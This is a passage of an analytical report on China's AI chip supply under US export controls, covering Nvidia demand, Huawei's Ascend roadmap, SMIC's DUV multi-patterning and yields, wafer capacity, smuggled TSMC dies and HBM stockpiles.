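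Meanwhile, Chinese companies were trying to buy a lesser Nvidia product, the RTX PRO 5500, which is meant for workstations and needs no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all of China passed 6 million, twice what Nvidia reportedly said it could make for the whole world in 2027. One source said buyers might get 5% to 10% of what they ordered. Buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need, so true demand is probably lower. Even so, these companies clearly still want Nvidia's hardware, including products not designed for large data centres.

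### Market shares

Huang has said that the controls reduced Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. IDC, a market research firm, found a more gradual change when it counted the AI cards (chips mounted on boards, ready to fit into servers) that suppliers shipped in China each year:

| Year | All AI cards | Chinese designers | Foreign designers |
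|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 1.4 million | 14% | 86%, nearly all Nvidia |
| 2024 | about 2.7 million | 30% | 70%, mostly Nvidia |
| 2025 | about 4 million | 41% | 59%: Nvidia 55%, AMD 4% |

Huawei shipped about 812,000 of the cards in 2025, a fifth of the market and half of the Chinese chipmakers' total. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, came next with about 265,000, followed by Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin with about 116,000 each. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's 2024 share at 66%, close to IDC's figure, and forecast that it would fall to about 8% within a few years. No full-year count for 2026 exists yet.

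Huang and IDC were measuring different things. Huang was describing new sales of data-centre chips after the H20 had stopped selling, and he had an interest in making the loss sound large because he wanted the controls loosened. IDC counted the whole year, including the months before April 2025. If H20s sold for $12,000 each, those Nvidia reported selling early that year would be only a small part of its 2.2 million cards. The rest were probably mostly slower products, many of which needed no licence.

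The market nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, so foreign companies shipped more cards even though their share fell. Chinese chip designers took a little over half of the growth.

The shift to Chinese chips was also larger in computing power than in number of cards. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, did roughly five times as many 16-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H20. American rules had left the H20, Nvidia's best legal chip in China, well behind the 910C in raw speed, though not in memory bandwidth or software.

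### Huawei's faster schedule

Huawei launched the first of its Ascend 910 chips in 2019, the year the US added it to the Entity List. The 910B followed, and then the 910C, which puts two processor dies in one package. In September 2025 Huawei published a plan to release the Ascend 950 in 2026, the 960 at the end of 2027 and the 970 at the end of 2028.

A year later, Huawei brought part of that plan forward. It has split the 960 into two chips, the 960DT and the 960PR. Huawei intends to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). DT stands for "decode" (writing an answer word by word) and training. The 960PR concentrates on 4-bit arithmetic, as HardverFokusz.hu reports in *Huawei* (2026). The 970 is due in 2028 and the newly announced 980 in 2029.

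The 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 9.6 terabytes per second, 2.4 times as fast as the Ascend 950, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is twice the H200's bandwidth. Huawei's 2025 plan listed the 960's speed as 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, almost exactly the same as the H100's. If Huawei meets its figures, in early 2027 it will have a chip that calculates about as fast as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, and has much better memory.

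Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by linking more of them into groups, called supernodes, that work on one task. It says it has shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to more than 370 customers, or fewer than three each on average, but did not say how many chips each one contains. Its next supernode will send data between chips as light, converting the signals right beside the processors. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei designed it for models with up to 10 trillion parameters. Linking slower chips takes more electricity and more chips to get the same result as faster ones, and Huawei is short of chips.

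The earlier launch does not guarantee more chips, since Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports this admission and notes that some of the announced numbers still need a data sheet. Even so, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reportedly bought 160,000 Huawei AI chips, and the big internet companies are also shifting their budgets to Chinese chips.

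Huawei's smaller rivals are also releasing chips. In May 2026, MetaX began mass production of the C600, which it says uses an entirely domestic manufacturing process.

### SMIC's record results

The foundry SMIC makes most of the advanced Chinese AI chips, and its 2026 results suggest that it has more customers than it can serve. In the second quarter, its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, up 36.1% from a year earlier, and its net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity, and it raised prices, telling customers to expect "fairer pricing" (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Third-quarter revenue rose to $3.19 billion, with 90.8% of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*).

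James argues that American sanctions have given SMIC a captive AI market. That is true of customers who need its most advanced process, since they can't go to TSMC. But SMIC's results are weak evidence of how many AI chips it makes, because most of its output is older kinds of chip for phones, cars, appliances and industrial equipment. SMIC doesn't publish its revenue by process, so outsiders can't separate the AI processors from the rest.

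SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said demand for "AI-related" chips had grown faster than the company expected. His examples were specialty memory, controllers, and BCD chips, which manage electric power. An AI server needs many of these, but none of them does the AI calculations, and foundries make BCD chips with far older processes than 7nm. SMIC could therefore have had the same record quarter without making more AI processors.

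The share of revenue from China is just as ambiguous. It has risen from about 80% in 2023, which shows that Chinese companies are buying more from a Chinese foundry, but they are buying all kinds of chips, not only AI chips. Zhao's forecast is more useful to buyers of AI chips. He expects a severe shortage of manufacturing capacity in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028, and thinks computing chips may stay scarce after that.

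### Why buyers still want Nvidia

By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s sold in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would be unlikely to pay this much if they could get enough Ascend chips that did the same job. Ascend chips are probably both too scarce and not good enough, though it's impossible to separate the two causes from prices alone. Chinese chips still don't match some of the H200's capabilities, and buyers especially value the H200 for training and for use with Nvidia's software.

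That software is CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007 for programming its chips. Most AI engineers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in a higher-level tool, usually PyTorch, which calls ready-made routines known as kernels. Each kernel does one job, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Nvidia's engineers and many others have spent years making kernels fast on Nvidia's chips, but those kernels don't run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei has its own equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, and an adapter that lets PyTorch use it.

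Moving a simple model to Ascend may take only a few changed lines of code. A leading AI developer has much more to do. Its engineers have usually written special kernels to save time or memory, and they have to rewrite these for a chip that organises its work differently. Then they have to check that the model still gives the same results, because small differences in rounding can build up over a long training run. Next they have to tune the code, because a chip that spends half its time waiting for data does only half the work it could. A long training run also needs software that recovers quickly when a chip fails.

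DeepSeek ran into these difficulties in 2025. The Financial Times reported that it tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend for inference. Huawei did train a 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 Ascend chips that year, but its engineers knew the hardware better than any customer could.

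Inference is easier than training to move to Chinese chips, which helps explain why Chinese officials wanted companies to start with it. A faulty chip spoils a few answers instead of interrupting a long training run, and a company has to adapt a model only once before serving it to millions of users. Chip designers can also do that work for their customers. Moore Threads, another Chinese designer, has adapted its platform to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, so someone who only wants to run one of these models doesn't need to write any kernels.

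Huawei says that 5,270 developers use its AI chip software each month. Nvidia counts about 6 million developers by a looser measure, but the gap is still very large. It matters most to universities and small companies, which rely on code that others have written and shared. A few dozen well-funded teams train the largest models, and they can afford to rewrite their software if they have to. Once they have done so, they have a reason to stay with Huawei, because going back to Nvidia would mean maintaining two versions of their software for a supplier that Washington or Beijing could cut off again.

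## How China makes advanced chips without EUV machines

Chinese companies that give up Nvidia's AI chips mostly depend on SMIC, which has to make advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead, and makes finer lines by patterning the same layer several times. Its newest process fits as many transistors into a square millimetre as one of TSMC's EUV processes. But the extra patterning is slow and expensive, and it probably ruins many chips.

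### The limit on one exposure

The finest line that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure depends on its light and its lens:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and a wider cone carries finer detail. The aperture can't exceed 1 in air, so the best DUV machines raise it to 1.35 by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the light-sensitive coating and the way the machine illuminates the pattern. Good engineering lowers k1, but it can't go below 0.25 for rows of repeated lines.

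With a k1 of 0.28, which is close to that floor, DUV immersion gives

0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm.

EUV, with a slightly easier k1 of 0.3, gives

0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nm.

The EUV machine has a much lower numerical aperture, but a wavelength 14 times shorter more than makes up for it.

Engineers usually quote the pitch, which is the width of a line plus the gap beside it. The smallest pitch is therefore twice the smallest feature, or about 80 nm for DUV and 25 nm for EUV. The finest wires in SMIC's newest process have a pitch of 32.5 nm. An EUV machine could in principle print them in one exposure, but the smallest pitch a DUV machine can print that way is more than twice as large.

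### More lines from the same exposure

SMIC gets around the limit with self-aligned patterning, which uses a printed line as a mould for two thinner ones:

1. The DUV machine prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. A second machine coats the wafer with a thin, even film, covering the tops and sides of the lines and the floor between them.
3. An etching machine strips the film from the tops and the floor but leaves it standing against both sides of each line.
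4. Another etch removes the temporary lines. Two strips of film remain for each one, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. A final etch uses the strips as a stencil and cuts the pattern into the material below.

To make finer lines, the factory uses the strips as a new set of temporary lines and repeats steps 2 to 4, which reduces the pitch to 20 nm. Doubling works down to a pitch of about 40 nm, and tighter pitches need quadrupling.

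The dimensions of a real SMIC chip fit this well. The most detailed public account is from SemiAnalysis. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. It concludes that SMIC prints lines at a pitch of 128 nm and quadruples them to form fins at a pitch of 32 nm. Fins are the upright slivers of silicon that carry current through each transistor. The finest wires, at a pitch of 32.5 nm, also appear to be quadrupled, while the two layers of wiring above them, at 38 and 40 nm, appear to be doubled. The wires further up are at least 80 nm apart, so SMIC can print them in a single exposure.

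The strips of film form closed loops around the temporary lines, but a circuit needs separate wires of different lengths. The factory therefore has to cut the loops with further exposures. Each exposure needs its own mask (the plate that carries the pattern) and must be aligned with the existing features to within a few nanometres.

The extra steps cost money in masks, materials and machine time. A plant with the same machines also finishes fewer wafers a month, because each wafer goes through them more often. Every added step can also ruin a chip. If each step spoiled one die in a thousand, a hundred extra steps would spoil about 10% of the dies. Small errors carry over too, because a film that is slightly too thick in the first round shifts every line that the second round makes from it. Ahmad and Wagner found wires of alternating widths, between 21.5 and 24 nm, in the layer that SMIC appears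 to quadruple.

### From mining chips to the Kirin 9030

CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* points out that TSMC was mass-producing 7nm chips with this kind of patterning, without EUV, by 2018. TSMC adopted EUV later because it was faster and more reliable. China could therefore still make 7nm chips after Washington persuaded the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of the country. The restrictions the US placed on SMIC in December 2020 also did little to prevent this. They set a presumption of denial for export licenses only on equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10nm and below, and factories use mostly the same machines for 14nm.

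SMIC was selling 7nm-class chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. These were cryptocurrency-mining chips, made with a process SMIC calls N+1. Mining chips were a sensible place to start because they lack the dense blocks of on-chip memory that make phone processors hard to manufacture.

On 29 August 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC made its processor, the Kirin 9000S, with its second 7nm-class process, N+2, and Huawei expected to put such chips in roughly 20 million phones that year. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Export Controls Are Quietly Frustrating China’s Ambitions* (2022) had acknowledged SMIC's earlier chips but judged that, without EUV, the company was unlikely to reach mass production in the foreseeable future. The paper's other prediction, that chips made without EUV would cost more, has proved more accurate.

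The Kirin 9000S is weaker evidence about the October 2022 controls than it seemed at the time. SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, so much of the development came before the controls. CSIS also reports that foreign specialists gave SMIC significant technical advice, and that the non-Americans among them continued to do so after October 2022.

Huawei used N+2 for two more phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, before it moved to N+3 with the Kirin 9030 in its Mate 80 phones. Measurements in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, by the Canadian chip-analysis company TechInsights, show that N+3 remains significantly less scaled than the leading commercial 5nm processes, although observers had speculated that the new chip was 5nm-class. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* places N+3 between 7nm and 5nm.

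### What the teardowns measured

To see what SMIC had achieved, Ahmad and Wagner sliced up a Kirin 9030 Pro and a MediaTek Helio G99 and imaged the slices with an electron microscope. The Helio G99 is a processor for cheap phones that TSMC makes on its N6 process. The two companies' processes are similar, both improved versions of an earlier 7nm-class one, but TSMC could buy any machine it wanted.

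The table compares N+3 with other processes. Most of the figures come from Ahmad and Wagner, but the density of TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, is from Epoch AI. The N+2 density is inferred from Ahmad and Wagner's measurements of the process's dimensions.

| Process | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Finest wiring pitch |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 93 | 40 nm |
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | about 40 nm |
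| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | 32.5 nm |
| TSMC N5, Samsung SF4 | about 138 | not given |
| Intel 18A | about 184 in its densest version | 36 nm in the chip on sale |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | not given |

SMIC's N+3 process has more closely spaced wires than 18A, the process Intel uses for its newest laptop processors, but 18A fits about 60% more transistors into the same area. N+3's tightest wires, with a pitch of 32.5 nm, make short connections inside each small block of transistors. The layer that carries signals between blocks matters more for packing a whole chip, and there N+3 has a pitch of 40 nm, the same as TSMC's N6. Intel also doesn't need such tight wiring, because 18A moves the power supply to the back of the wafer and leaves the whole front for signals. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* adds that 18A is considerably more energy-efficient.

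SMIC also increases N+3's density through the design and layout of its transistors. Each transistor has only two fins, where early processes of this type used three or four, which saves space but lets less current through. Unlike N6, N+3 places each transistor's electrical contact directly on top of the working part instead of off to one side. It also leaves narrower gaps between neighbouring blocks. A foundry can use most of these methods only a limited number of times.

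The Kirin 9030 does worst on energy efficiency. One of Apple's small, low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it about 5.4 times as efficient. This comparison is a little unfair to Huawei, because any company's fastest core trades efficiency for speed. But Apple's fastest core from 2020, in the M1, does 57% more integer work than Huawei's at about the same power. Overall, the Kirin 9030 performs like the best Android phones of three years earlier.

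Part of the gap comes from Huawei's processor design. The company's fastest core does roughly as much per clock cycle as a design that Arm, the British chip designer, released in 2021, and a better manufacturing process wouldn't change that. The teardown can't separate the effects of design and manufacturing, because no company makes the same processor on both N+3 and a leading TSMC process. The efficiency gap matters more in a data centre than in a phone, since an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and its owner pays for the electricity and the cooling.

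### How much further DUV can go

Ahmad and Wagner sketch what SMIC could do next. An N+4 process with shorter blocks might reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about 20% more than N+3 and level with TSMC's N5. SMIC would have to shrink the wiring between blocks from 40 nm to about 35, though, and the formula shows why this is awkward. Even at the floor of k1 = 0.25, a DUV machine can't print features below

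0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm,

and this is also the smallest pitch that doubling can reach. At 35 nm SMIC would have to quadruple that layer too. Each change is plausible by itself, but Ahmad and Wagner expect that together they would make N+4 harder, slower to develop and more expensive than N+3 was.

After that, SMIC could copy Intel by moving power and some contacts to the back of the wafer. This might bring an N+5 process to 164 million, about the density of the faster version of Intel's 18A. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's over the next five years.

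Huawei is trying a different approach, stacking one layer of logic on another. It calls this LogicFolding and first used it in the Kirin 9050 Pro, which it unveiled in September 2026. Huawei says the design raises density without a finer manufacturing process (TechNode, *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, 2026). The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut one open (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*). The chip consists of two dies joined face to face, copper to copper. The upper die does most of the calculating and appears to be made on N+3. The lower die holds mainly memory and connections and appears to be made on the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed either process. Some signals can pass between the dies instead of crossing the chip on long wires, which saves time and power.

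Huawei reports that its new chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its previous one, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher top speed. The density figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, so it shows how many transistors fit into a phone, not how many SMIC can make. A folded chip uses silicon from two wafers, and SMIC gets no more transistors out of each wafer than before.

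Huawei does not plan to fold its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Phone chips are easier to stack. They give off perhaps 10 watts, which is fairly easy to remove, and their smaller dies are less likely to have defects. This matters because a stack works only if both of its dies do. If 70% of phone dies work, as Epoch AI assumes for illustration, about half of two-die stacks would. At the same defect rate, only 12% of dies the size of a large AI chip would work, and little more than 1% of stacks. A factory can avoid some of this waste by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, but not if it bonds whole wafers together. Epoch thinks LogicFolding relies most on machines that bond whole wafers.

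### Yield and the size of the die

AI chips use very large dies, and these suffer most from an imperfect process. If fatal defects fall at random on the wafer, the share of dies that escape them all is

yield = e^(−area × defect density),

with the area in square centimetres and the defect density in defects per square centimetre. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies of about 665 mm² each, or 6.65 cm². A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 of them, allowing for the incomplete ones around the edge. At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield is e^(−0.665), or 51%, and 41 of the 80 dies work. At 0.25, it is e^(−1.66), or 19%, and only 15 work.

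These defect rates are illustrative, since SMIC doesn't publish its own. The same sums for other sizes of die give:

| Die | Dies per wafer | Working at 0.1 defects per cm² | Working at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020 phone processor) | 459 | 400 | 326 |
| 400 mm² (each of two in the Ascend 950) | 143 | 96 | 53 |
| 665 mm² (each of two in the Ascend 910C) | 80 | 41 | 15 |
| 814 mm² (Nvidia H100) | 63 | 28 | 8 |

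If the defect rate rises from the lower figure to the higher one, a maker of phone chips loses less than a fifth of its output, while a maker of dies for the 910C loses almost two thirds. SMIC can therefore supply phone chips in bulk and still struggle to make AI chips on the same production line, so tens of millions of Huawei phones were never good evidence that large AI chips would follow.

Published estimates of SMIC's yield are closer to the bad case. A CSIS report put it at about 20% for fully functional 910C dies, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. For a die of 665 mm², that would mean about 0.24 defects per cm². Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for the phone chip, which would mean 0.26 defects per cm². A March 2025 headline in DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, put SMIC's yield at one-third of TSMC's.

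The formula probably underestimates the yield of large dies slightly, because real defects tend to cluster and several may land on the same die. Designers can also switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a slower chip, so SMIC's usable output may be higher than 20%. But these estimates predate N+3, which needs more patterning than N+2 and may have started with more defects.

Huawei has made its dies smaller, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, while the 910C had two of 665 mm². At 0.25 defects per cm², a wafer gives about 26 pairs of working dies for the 950, compared with 7 or 8 for the 910C, and about twice as much working silicon in total. However, Huawei has to join more of the smaller dies to build an equally powerful chip, and packaging can fail too. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also considers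 smaller dies with advanced packaging a possible way for China to offset its less advanced processes.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

Estimates of China's 7nm-class capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Nikkei's sources said in February 2026 that the whole country was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at the 7nm and 5nm levels. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that the same sources gave a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these figures conservative.

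Other evidence is mixed. CSIS's sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month of 7nm by the end of 2025. The bank UBS estimated that China could process 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 28nm and all finer nodes combined. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* infers that SMIC's 7nm lines process considerably fewer.

One can also estimate wafer use from the number of chips produced. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs. Even if SMIC made every die, these would take about 8,000 wafers a month at 0.25 defects per cm², or 10,000 if one chip in five failed in packaging. CSIS cites analysts who said Huawei expected to sell 60 million smartphones in 2024, most or all of them with its own processors. At 326 working dies a wafer, that many phone chips would take about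 15,000 wafers a month, more than the Ascend chips.

Together, these come to 23,000 to 25,000 wafers a month for Huawei alone, already more than Nikkei's figure for all of China. The phone forecast is old and the defect rate is a guess, so Nikkei's figure could still be right, but this estimate suggests the true number is somewhat higher. SemiAnalysis says that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies a month, but even if every die worked, 20,000 wafers would hold only 1.6 million of the 910C's dies, or 2.9 million of the 950's.

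The calculation also helps explain an apparent disagreement about what is holding Chinese AI chips back. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than design. Epoch AI says that Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. Both could be right. Huawei's AI chips need only a modest part of SMIC's advanced capacity, and Huawei probably gets priority, so it can run out of memory before wafers. Smaller designers such as Cambricon, Biren and Baidu's chip company have to share what is left after Huawei's phones and AI chips, so wafers may well be harder for them to get than memory.

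### New plants

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026. According to TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025), the same report described three plants for Huawei's AI chips that could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. Two companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, are building pilot lines, some for processes finer than 10nm. Pilot lines are used to get a process working, and turning one into a factory that makes chips in quantity may take years.

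Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is further along. It can reportedly make 7nm-class chips already and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders, and Huawei has also given Hua Hong technical help. A licence saves years of trial and error, but a new plant still needs time to reduce defects, so Hua Hong's first wafers will probably yield fewer good chips than SMIC's.

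The spread of the process to other companies makes it harder to hold China back by restricting SMIC alone. Nikkei's sources also mentioned a goal of adding capacity for 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. That is more than a third of the roughly 1.3 million wafers TSMC processes each month across all its processes, and China would be adding it in about four years, entirely for advanced chips. Even a much smaller expansion depends on getting the chipmaking machines, and multiple patterning needs more of them per wafer than EUV would.

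## Foreign dies and memory inside Chinese AI chips

Many AI chips sold as Chinese have contained foreign parts, so higher output at SMIC doesn't necessarily mean more of them. TechInsights took apart several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C and found processor dies from TSMC and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The samples are too few to show how many 910Cs were built this way, but estimates of Huawei's stockpiles suggest that a large share were.

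Huawei obtained some of the foreign dies and memory in its AI chips by evading the export controls, and others by buying them before the controls took effect. These parts let Huawei sell chips and win customers while SMIC was still struggling with yield. Now that SMIC can make more dies, Chinese companies need more memory to go with them, which gives them a reason to smuggle it.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

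TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when stricter American rules took effect. In October 2024 TechInsights opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, citing Reuters, says TSMC also suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order reportedly matched the die. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

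Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies for Huawei's shell companies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis puts the number at more than 2.9 million. Epoch AI values the purchases at about $500 million, or roughly $170 a die at SemiAnalysis's count.

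At its estimated yields, SMIC gets about 15 good dies of this size from a wafer. It would have needed about 193,000 wafers to make 2.9 million of them, or 16,000 wafers a month for a year. That is most of what Nikkei's sources thought all of China was making at 7nm and 5nm in early 2026. Because TSMC made the dies, SMIC could use that capacity for phone processors.

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's stock of foreign dies to run out within nine months. It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and it expected 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs with two dies each. These chips contain about 2 million dies. If packaging ruins a fifth of the chips, as Epoch assumes, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million. If SemiAnalysis' count of the stock is right, around 450,000 dies would have been left at the end of 2025,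 even if SMIC had supplied none. If CSIS's count of 2 million is right, the stock would have run out in the autumn of 2025 without dies from SMIC.

Other foreign-made parts may still be coming in. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei has used shell companies to get TSMC to make its network switches and its data-centre CPU, the general-purpose processor that works alongside the AI chips. If so, this also frees capacity at SMIC.

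### The foundry rule

TSMC's failure to spot the order is less surprising than it sounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a contract may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that a foundry that does analyse it may still struggle to tell how fast the chip will be.

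In 2023, BIS warned foundries that a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM probably needed a licence. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and pay another company to package it into a faster chip. Huawei's 910C, for example, gains performance by combining two dies in one package.

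The rule of January 2025 therefore relies on facts that are harder to misstate. A foundry knows which process it is using, and it can establish the number of transistors in the finished chip together with the packaging company. The rule applies to foundries and also to outside companies that package and test chips. Both must presume that a logic chip made at 16nm, 14nm or below is a restricted AI chip, wherever it is going. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

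- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets BIS's criteria for an authorised one.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the same thing.

This would probably have caught the dies that went to Huawei. At the density of TSMC's N6 process, 30 billion transistors fill about 280 square millimetres. Huawei's die is about 665 square millimetres, so it would exceed the limit even at half that density. BIS also added 16 companies to the Entity List that month, including Sophgo. Of the 16, 14 were in China and 2 in Singapore.

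A shell company could still try the second or third route, since neither required the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to approve the designer. In November 2026 BIS cut the number of routes open to designers that are neither approved nor authorised in places that need a licence for AI chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the routes left to them depend on where they or their ultimate parents are based. Singapore and Malaysia now need licences, so a new design company there can no longer rely on a packager's assurance to get its chips released.

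South Korean companies may lose business as a result. Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers had used the approved-packager route as a fast track for designers in third countries, according to the ETNews article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). The newspaper describes the cut as drastic and intended to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies abroad. Legitimate start-ups will also have to wait for BIS. The rule comes too late to affect the dies Huawei already has.

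### Why an AI chip needs HBM

To make HBM, a manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through DRAM dies and fills the holes with copper. It grinds the dies down to a few hundredths of a millimetre and stacks eight or more on a base die. The copper columns, called through-silicon vias, carry power and data between layers. A slab of silicon joins the finished stack to the processor with thousands of connections, more than an ordinary circuit board could hold.

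The vias take up space. SK Hynix's ordinary DDR4 memory stores 85% more data per square millimetre than its HBM3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. The same article calls the tools for making vias the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM.

A language model needs the speed because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's parameters from memory. Take a model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes, on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The chip reads 4 terabytes a second, so it can go through the parameters

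4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 times a second,

and a single user gets at most 57 tokens a second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion. The chip does 1,000 trillion operations a second, so it could calculate

1,000 trillion ÷ 140 billion ≈ 7,100 tokens a second.

With one user, the processor would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid this by serving many users each time the chip reads the parameters, but keeping this processor busy would take about 125 users at once, and each conversation takes up its own memory. With slower memory, at 1.6 terabytes a second, it would take over 300.

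Reading a prompt is different because the chip can process all of its tokens together, so one pass through the parameters serves thousands of them. Huawei built the Ascend 950PR for this job. It has the same processor dies as the 950DT but reads its memory at only 1.6 terabytes a second. Epoch thinks the memory is probably close to LPDDR, the low-power kind used in phones, which CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, can produce in quantity. A chip without HBM can therefore still be used to read prompts, but another chip with HBM has to write the answers. SemiAnalysis considered LPDDR-like memory unsuitable for the leading language models.

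### The rush before the memory controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Companies had until 31 December to comply. The controls cover memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack, a limit that all HBM then in production exceeded.

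Chinese buyers had expected the HBM controls for months. SemiAnalysis estimates that they acquired 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Samsung had won little business from Western AI chip companies and had memory to sell. In 2022 BIS had refused to delay its equipment controls by six months because buyers would stockpile, but the HBM controls left buyers a month, in which they acquired more than half of their stockpile.

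A 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte HBM stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million chips. CSIS likewise concluded that Huawei had enough HBM for more than a year's production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025).

Epoch has worked out how much was left for 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile and that 80% of its chips survived packaging:

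- Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks
- Used in 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight: 6.1 million
- Used in total, including failed packages: 6.1 million ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million
- Left over: 2.8 million stacks, enough for about 280,000 910Cs

Epoch raises the last figure to 430,000, because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025.

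### Memory bought since

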